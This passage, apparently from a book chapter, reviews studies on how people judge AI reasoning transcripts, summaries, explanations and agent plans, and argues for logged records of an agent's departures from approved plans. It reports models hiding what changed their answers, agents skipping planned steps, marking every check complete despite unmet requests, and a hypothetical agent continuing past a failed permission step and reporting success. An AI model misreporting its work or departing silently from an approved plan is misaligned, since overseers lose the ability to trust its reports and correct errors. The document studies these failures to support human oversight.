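In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read a transcript accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was the highest of the five groups, just ahead of the group that read arguments on both sides. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that transcripts, like one-sided arguments, are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell the difference. The quoted description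 fits the one-sided argument better, because it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, though only by about four points.

None of these differences is reliable, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and a gap of ten points could easily be chance. All four kinds of text probably helped a little, but none helped much, since every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

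Readers were poor judges of how useful the texts were. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, although the argument was written by a different model that had played no part in reaching it. They said the same of the actual transcript in 56.5% of cases, the lowest rate of the four texts. When readers found a transcript helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing transcript may therefore be a useful warning, because a model tends to write confusingly when its reasoning is confused.

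Another experiment tested whether people can find a mistake in the text itself. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people short pieces of reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats and planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of them. People located 95.5% of the planted errors in plain step-by-step text and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the texts without errors. When the text first stated a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (26%) than the plain text (22%). Each person judged each format only once for errors, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two formats is large.

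This is the best result for transcripts in any of these studies, but the conditions favoured them. The texts averaged about four steps, and readers could check them against the problem. A raw transcript can run to thousands of words and include false starts. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a program, ReasonDiag, that helps with longer texts by flagging suspect statements and tracing the problems back to the few statements where they began. It raises many false alarms, 44% of them only because the flagged statement followed from an earlier suspect one. A person still has to check the statements where the problems seem to begin.

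Finding a mistake is also less conclusive than it was with MYCIN, where a bad rule in the trace had contributed to the advice. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), models don't use most errors in their transcripts to derive the final answer. They may abandon the faulty attempt or carry on as if the error weren't there. A reader who spots a wrong sum has to find out whether anything later depended on it, and Levy's readers answered that kind of question little better than chance.

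*LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller study, reports a more favourable overall result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how trustworthy someone or something was, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The overall gain in accuracy could include losses on the questions where the model was wrong, but it is evidence that written reasoning can help people make better judgements when the model is usually right.

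### What the companies show

Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can read its transcripts in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold theirs.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, it hid the model's transcripts from users. It showed them a summary written by a model instead, and trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the transcript in its answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave several reasons for this. The company wanted to be able to monitor transcripts for signs that a model was manipulating its user, so it had to avoid training the model to make its transcripts polite or compliant, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered text that resulted. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers had to pay for text they couldn't see.

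According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, no setting returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic's newer models omit the summary by default. Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting it is speed, since the answer can start sooner, and that summaries provide the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse".

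Google also returns summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* says the summaries offer "insights into the model's internal reasoning process", and elsewhere Google calls them "synthesized versions" of the model's raw thoughts. *Gemini の思考*, a newer Google page in Japanese, tells developers to allow for pieces of reasoning that have no summary.

The commercial motive for hiding transcripts is familiar from the 1980s, when developers worried that rule traces would help competitors copy their systems. Bhambri and colleagues' experiment shows that a rival could realistically use transcripts to train its own model. OpenAI's argument about monitoring is also serious, because there is evidence that training a model to produce pleasing transcripts can make them less honest. But if users never see the transcript, only the company can check the summary against it.

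### A summary as a reconstruction

A summary is a reconstructive explanation, because a separate process writes it from reasoning that another model has done. It stays closer to its source than REX's account of the dam did, because a summariser is supposed to condense what is there, whereas REX could add causes that played no part in the expert system's reasoning. But the transcript being summarised may already omit what decided the answer, while REX started from the expert system's own data and conclusions.

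Suppose a model changes its answer from Jupiter to Saturn because the question mentions a professor's opinion. Its transcript contains 40 lines about how fast the planets spin and one line about the professor probably being right. A summary of the main ideas could easily leave out the line about the professor. In the tests described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints that had changed its answer. If a summariser kept nine out of ten of those acknowledgements, people who read only the summaries would learn of about 35% of the hints. If it kept half, they would learn of fewer than 20%.

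The summariser also has to pick out the important parts of the transcript. If it works only from the words, it has the same task as Levy's readers. It may do better than they did, but a passage it picks out may still have made no difference to the answer.

Summaries can also remove warnings. REX's filter dropped the age of the dam, which was the only sign of a bad rule. A summary of a transcript may likewise leave out failed attempts and guesses that would have given readers reason to be careful. Bhambri and colleagues asked for summaries that were "very concise and clear" and highlighted key events and outcomes. That instruction does little to preserve signs of hesitation. Their readers found the summaries far easier to follow. In Palod's experiment, people with summaries judged 56.2% of answers correctly, compared with 60.4% for those with full transcripts. The gap is too small to be conclusive,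 but it gives no sign that summaries improved people's judgements.

Summaries may be most useful to people who already know the answer and so need them least. In the same experiment, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 79.2% of the model's answers correctly with a summary and 63.6% with a full transcript. Those who thought they might solve it with more time judged 51.8% correctly with a summary and 61.7% with a transcript. The groups were small, so this is only a hint that summaries help people who can check them and mislead people who can't quite check them.

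Someone reading a model's summary also can't select a sentence to see the part of the transcript it is based on, whereas a physician using MYCIN could ask HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most chatbot users never open a summary of the model's reasoning. They read the answer and the paragraph of support that comes with it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this paragraph in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, all with two possible answers, and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

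| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values of d′ mean people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful explanation should.

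Sources give people something to check that the model didn't write, but most people (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may also have been more careful.

Some explanations contained contradictions that could help readers spot a wrong answer. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with these 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. Southwick's standard was that an explanation should let the user refute a conclusion, and the self-contradictory explanations met it better. If a company trained its model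 to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate, users would lose this help in spotting errors.

Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came alone, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation.

### Asking the model why

MYCIN and PEA answered questions from stored records. When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, it writes a new passage by the same process that produced the answer.

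What the model can see at that point depends on the software around it. With Anthropic's recent models, the software keeps the transcripts from earlier in the conversation. With some older ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, it removes them when the user sends a new message, so the model has to explain its answer from the conversation alone. The model that did the reasoning also never receives the summary a user may have read, so a user who asks what a phrase in the summary meant is asking about another model's words. Some Claude models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in an answer.

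Keeping the transcript doesn't guarantee an accurate reply either. Claude 3.5 Haiku still had the sum in its context when it wrongly described how it had added the numbers.

Suppose a chatbot advises a householder to throw away the food in a freezer, and the householder asks whether it took the frosty garage into account. The model could reply that it did, even if it hadn't, because that is a natural thing to write next. A program that looked up its record would report that no rule mentioned the garage. But the model could also reply that the food may well be fine in that case. This would be a poor account of how it reached its first answer, but much better advice. Unlike PEA, a language model can work through the problem again when a user objects.

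Users are therefore better off treating a follow-up answer as new evidence about the subject than as a report on the old answer. They have to judge this evidence too, because a model may change its answer when challenged, whether or not its first answer was right.

Before running the larger experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people question ChatGPT. Each participant first answered three questions and could ask ChatGPT whatever they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants went along with it in nine of them. They then tried the same questions again with a list of suggested prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons why the answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a mistake in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so the extra conversation raised confidence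 more often than it changed answers.

Some participants did catch ChatGPT's mistakes. One noticed that it had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked about the individual facts over three more rounds, and got the right answer. Another accepted its calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they learned from a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong. Across both attempts, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

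### Conversation with a record behind it

A designer could combine the two approaches by giving a language model an accurate record and having it explain that record to users. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment close to this with 306 people. The participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a prediction from a separate program, which was right 70% of the time. Five tools could explain the prediction. For example, one ranked the facts about the applicant by their influence on the prediction, and another found the smallest change that would reverse it.

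One group saw only the prediction. A second could open the tools on a dashboard, and a third used them through a scripted chat with buttons. A fourth used a version of that chat that also referred to the reasons participants had given for their own first decision. The fifth typed questions to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose a tool, ran it and put the results into words, so its replies drew on real calculations about the prediction.

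| How people got explanations | Switched when the program was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the program was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about their own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language model | 48% | 11% | 63% |

People who had first decided correctly kept their decision when the advice was wrong more than half the time if they had no explanations, and about one time in nine if they had the language model. People who used the scripted chat made significantly better use of good advice, but they also gave up more of their own correct decisions, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The people who talked to the language model were also worst at naming the facts that had most influenced the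 prediction, although they took 62 minutes on average, nearly three times as long as those with no explanations. He and colleagues added the language-model group as a follow-up to their planned comparison, so its results need to be replicated.

He and his colleagues suspect that an easy conversation makes people feel they have understood. If so, an accurate record isn't enough to prevent the problem. The tools correctly showed how the program had reached its prediction, but people can't tell whether a prediction is right from how much a fact influenced it or from the smallest change that would reverse it.

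*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports a milder outcome. In its preliminary results, 42 people corrected the predictions of a deliberately weakened program and reduced its average error from 121 to 99. Being able to talk to a language model about the program, rather than having only fixed information, made no measurable difference to their performance.

The model can also ask the questions, which should help it understand what a person wants. But *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of 180 people, found that when the resulting text still contained an error, people whom the model had asked clarifying questions agreed with the faulty paragraph more often than the others did (66% compared with 57%) and reported the error less often (30% compared with 38%). They may have assumed that the model had got things right because it had consulted them.

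The same study asked people afterwards whether they had noticed the errors. Those who noticed one usually reported it in a follow-up request. Those who only suspected that something was wrong agreed with the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, and 1% of them raised the error with the model.

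## Explaining the plans of language-model agents

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by editing files, running commands or clicking through websites. Many agents first write a plan and wait for the user to approve it. As with an answer, the user has to accept or reject the plan, but the agent has not acted yet, so the user can correct a mistake by editing the plan. Once the agent has sent a payment or deleted a file, the mistake may be impossible to undo.

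To judge a plan, people need to know things that the explanation of an answer can leave out: what must be true for a step to work, what else the step will change, what the alternatives are, and where they can still stop and go back. The good human advisers in the studies Woods cited could tell computer users most of this.

### Lathes and driving routes

Kühn and Birk's program RIETO explained plans for making metal parts on a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. A plan was a sequence of cuts, each with its own tool, path, speed, feed and depth. The user clicked on one of these values and asked "Why?", "Why not?" (proposing another value) or "Info?", which listed all the information in RIETO relevant to the choice. "Source?" named the textbook or expert behind a rule.

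RIETO had no "How?" question because it did not use the steps the planner had taken to reach its plan. Like REX, it reconstructed a reason. To answer "Why?", it narrowed down its rules as follows.

1. It collected every rule about the value in question, including rules that favoured a different value.
2. It kept the rules whose conditions held for this part.
3. It kept those that agreed with the whole solution. If a rule recommended both a low speed and a low feed, and the plan had a low speed but a high feed, RIETO wouldn't use that rule to justify the speed.
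4. It chose the rule that fitted the case most specifically.

In the published session, a user asks why a cutting tool has an insert (a replaceable tip) of size 15. RIETO answers that cuts with a medium chip section call for a square insert of that size. The user then asks why, and where the recommendation comes from.

"Why not?" was probably the most useful question for someone reviewing a plan. RIETO sorted its arguments into those for the planned value, those for the user's alternative and those that fitted both. If all of them supported the alternative, it reported this. It could also do this for a plan that a person had written. But each question covered only one value or rule, so a user couldn't ask how changing the second cut would affect the fifth. Kühn and Birk report no trial with users.

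Haller's *Planning Text about Plans Interactively* describes a program that discusses driving routes. Its two possible purposes are to describe a route well enough for the user to drive it and to persuade the user to choose it. In one dialogue, the program recommends Maple over Sheridan. When the user asks "Why not go on Sheridan?", it replies that Sheridan is possible but Maple avoids heavy traffic. In another, it adds that the user could take Sheridan if the traffic were light, which tells the user when to change the plan. If the user asks why there is heavy traffic, the program answers that it is rush hour and returns to the route.

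For simplicity, Haller assumed that the program's knowledge is correct and that the user believes whatever the program states. These assumptions work when a user is asking for directions, but Haller thought they were wrong for cooperative work, in which a system has to revise its knowledge when something unexpected happens. Today's agents do this kind of work.

### Plans that users can edit

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. It shows its plan as a list of steps, and the user can edit them, ask for a new plan or press a button to accept. If the agent later needs a different plan, it has to ask the user again. The prototype also checks individual actions, using developers' labels that mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's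 approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether a click does.

Twelve people tried the prototype. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and many thought the agent followed its plans faithfully. But some said it had ignored their changes, and several found the plans wordy, with more than one idea in a step. Three wanted an easier way to see how a plan had changed. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it, but no separate place for a reason, a precondition or a rejected alternative. This may not matter much in a short plan, and the median plan had two steps in three of the four benchmarks the researchers ran.

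Plans for software are often longer. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a "plan mode", in which the agent studies the existing code and proposes changes before making any. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who used such agents. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or just approved them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One described a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

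The researchers then built Waypoint, which has the agent write a more informative plan. *AgentClick (2026)* describes a related tool for inspecting, editing and approving the plans of agents that run in a terminal. A Waypoint plan includes:

- what the agent inspected, and what it couldn't reach;
- its assumptions, with the evidence for each, or else a test to come or the consequence if the assumption is false;
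- its main decisions, with reasons and the alternatives it rejected;
- the checks that will show whether each phase has worked, including any that only a person can make.

This covers much more of what a reviewer needs than a list of steps does. However, the agent writes all of it, and it can list only the assumptions it has identified.

Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with an ordinary plan mode. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with six in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added to the software's behaviour 15 times, compared with seven. They also said they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they didn't do significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Nobody planted mistakes in the plans, so it is unknown whether their greater willingness was justified.

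### Trust in plausible plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. They chose three tasks with perfect plans and three with imperfect ones. The study had four conditions, which differed in whether people could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan. For each task, people said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

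| Task | Rating of original plan (out of 5) | Trusted by people who couldn't edit it | Correct outcome, no involvement | Correct outcome, involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

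Overall, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of the perfect ones and 87% of the imperfect ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart (d′ = 0). According to He and colleagues, the plans' clear, logical structure may have made them look trustworthy.

It was also hard to judge from a plan's text whether the agent would succeed. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. The trip plan was perfect, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The credit card plan was imperfect but usually worked, so trusting it was reasonable.

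On average, editing improved the currency plan slightly and made all three perfect plans worse. Correcting the agent while it worked was more useful. It raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23% even when people couldn't edit the plan. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time on its own and 56% with people involved in both stages, which was not a significant difference. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very weak by current standards, so we can infer little about today's agents from these success rates. The finding about trust is more likely to hold, since newer models write even more plausible plans.

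### Four answers about one step

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to move the customer database to a new server. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Copy the database to the new server, which takes six hours.
2. Block changes to the old database.
3. Copy the changes made since step 1 began, which takes 20 minutes.
4. Connect the shop's website to the new database.
5. Delete the old database.

The owner wants to know about step 2. The agent could give four kinds of answer.

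| Kind of answer | What the agent tells the owner |
|---|---|
| Trace | I read the website's settings, counted about 40 changes a minute in the database's log, and then added step 2 to my draft. |
| Justification | Any change that reaches the old database after the last copy will be missing from the new one. |
| Strategic | The long copy can run while customers use the site. Blocking changes only during the short one keeps the interruption to 20 minutes. |
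| What if | If I skip this step, up to 800 changes could go missing. If I do it, no program can save anything for 20 minutes. If step 3 fails, I can lift the block and the shop can carry on as before. |

The trace would help someone who maintains the agent. The justification lets the owner work out that the step is unnecessary if the shop is closed and nothing is changing. The strategic answer gives a method that also works for other databases, as NEOMYCIN's did for other diseases.

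Only the last answer mentions side effects. After reading it, the owner may remember that a billing program charges customers at 2 a.m. and saves the payments in this database. The agent could not have known this if nobody had written it down, just as the agent in Felder and colleagues' interviews missed the restriction in another team's wiki. The owner's objection acts as a critique of the agent's plan, the reverse of the critiquing systems of the 1980s, in which the program critiqued the user's plan.

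The owner also needs to know when they can still stop the move. Until step 4, abandoning it wastes only time. After that, new orders go into the new database, so going back means copying them to the old one. Step 5 deletes the old database, so the owner can no longer go back to it. A careful owner might tell the agent to wait a week before that step.

### Whether the agent keeps to its plan

With many agents, an approved plan is only part of the text the model uses to choose each action. As the work goes on, error messages and file contents add to that text, and the plan has less influence. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which an agent fixed software faults with one of four models. In the standard setting, the instructions were to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, repair it and test the repair. Some models followed these instructions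 closely, while others skipped steps or changed the order. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carried out plans they had written themselves. A program checked whether all the planned steps appeared in the agent's actions in the right order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model and the type of task, 12% to 68% of runs passed. Longer plans passed much less often. When DeepSeek-V4 worked on websites, for example, 73% of its shortest plans passed, compared with 31% of those with six or seven steps and 6% of those with more than ten.

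The researchers also built software that forced the agent to follow the plan it had declared. Success on simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, and on software faults from 36% to 44%. Keeping to the plan may not explain all of the gain on household tasks, because the best method there also gave the agent more attempts by carrying out several plans and keeping the most promising result.

Departing from a plan can be sensible. In some of Liu and colleagues' runs, an agent did worse with a poor plan than with none. It wrote a faulty test to reproduce the problem and wasted effort trying to pass it, whereas the same model with no plan skipped the test and fixed the fault. Forcing an agent to follow its plan exactly would therefore be a mistake, but the user should find out when it departs from the plan.

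Users may not check whether an agent followed its plan. According to Felder and colleagues, some of the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* assumed that it had, and used the plan as a proxy for the work so that they had less code to check. Felder and colleagues tested this assumption by having agents carry out all 32 plans from their own experiment and tracing the requests that developers had added. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones, though the two sets of requests were different, so this isn't a clean comparison.

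Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, including one that left out the planned web and mobile changes. Another plan was to add one shared module instead of changing 83 places separately. The agent added the module but used it in one place and made separate changes across 34 files.

### A record of departures

Suppose the agent moving the database doesn't have permission to block changes. It tries, gets an error message and goes on to step 3. The website works on the new server, and the agent reports that it has finished. The owner approved a plan that included the block, and has no reason to look for missing orders. A record of the departure would contain:

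- *Planned:* block changes to the old database.
- *Done:* the attempt failed, and the agent continued without the block.
- *Possible consequence:* changes made during the last copy may be missing.
- *Evidence:* the error message and the times at which the copy started and ended.
- *Remedy:* find the missing changes in the old database and copy them across.

The remedy works only before the agent reaches step 5. A final report would therefore come too late, and the owner needs the record before the next step that can't be undone.

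Such a record can be more reliable than a reasoning transcript because the software around the model can log each command and its result, regardless of what the model writes about them. MYCIN kept its history tree in much the same way. The log doesn't show why the agent continued without the block, but the owner can repair the damage without knowing that.

Matching actions to the plan is harder. A program can easily check whether a block was in force, but not whether a module does what the developer intended. In Waypoint, agents are asked to attach evidence to each check they complete. In the experiment, the agents marked as complete all 161 checks they could make themselves, although they had failed to follow two of the developers' requests. Felder and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's account of its work separate from independent checks.

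In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether another model could find the decisions a user should check. In one part, they changed a program's behavior without causing its existing tests to fail, for instance by making it accept similar answers where the documentation required an exact match. In another, the models read real coding sessions up to the point where a user had objected, and had to identify the decision that led to the objection. The researchers' method of grouping related evidence improved most results. But none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure for the real sessions, so a user who relied on such a model would still miss many decisions.

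### When plans are too long to read

The obvious objection is that nobody will read the explanations. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees read at most a page before accepting a plan, and another had become used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In their experiment, reviewing and revising a Waypoint plan took 18 minutes on average, compared with 8 for an ordinary plan. The agent then needed about 22 minutes to write the code. If review time grew in proportion to coding time, a plan for several days' work would take days to review, and Oota and colleagues' results suggest that the agent would be less likely to follow such a long plan.

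It is also hard to show that the effort helps. Felder and colleagues ran the agents 16 times with no plan, and those runs passed all the tests too. For a small change that is easy to undo, it is probably better to skip the plan and check the result.

For longer jobs, designers can reduce what people have to read. Waypoint collapses the details that only the agent needs, and Magentic-UI interrupts the user for actions that may be irreversible. In a database plan with 60 steps, the owner might review only the block, the switch to the new server and the deletion, plus any departures from the plan. Too many interruptions would add back the work this saves. Half of the people who tried Magentic-UI thought it shouldn't have asked before adding an item to a shopping cart.

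If the agent selects which steps to show for review, it may leave out the one it has misunderstood. A fixed rule in the surrounding software, such as always stopping before a deletion, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement and works equally well for a plan of five steps or 500. But no such rule would have warned the owner about the billing program. To catch that problem, the owner has to read at least the side effects of the steps that interrupt other programs.
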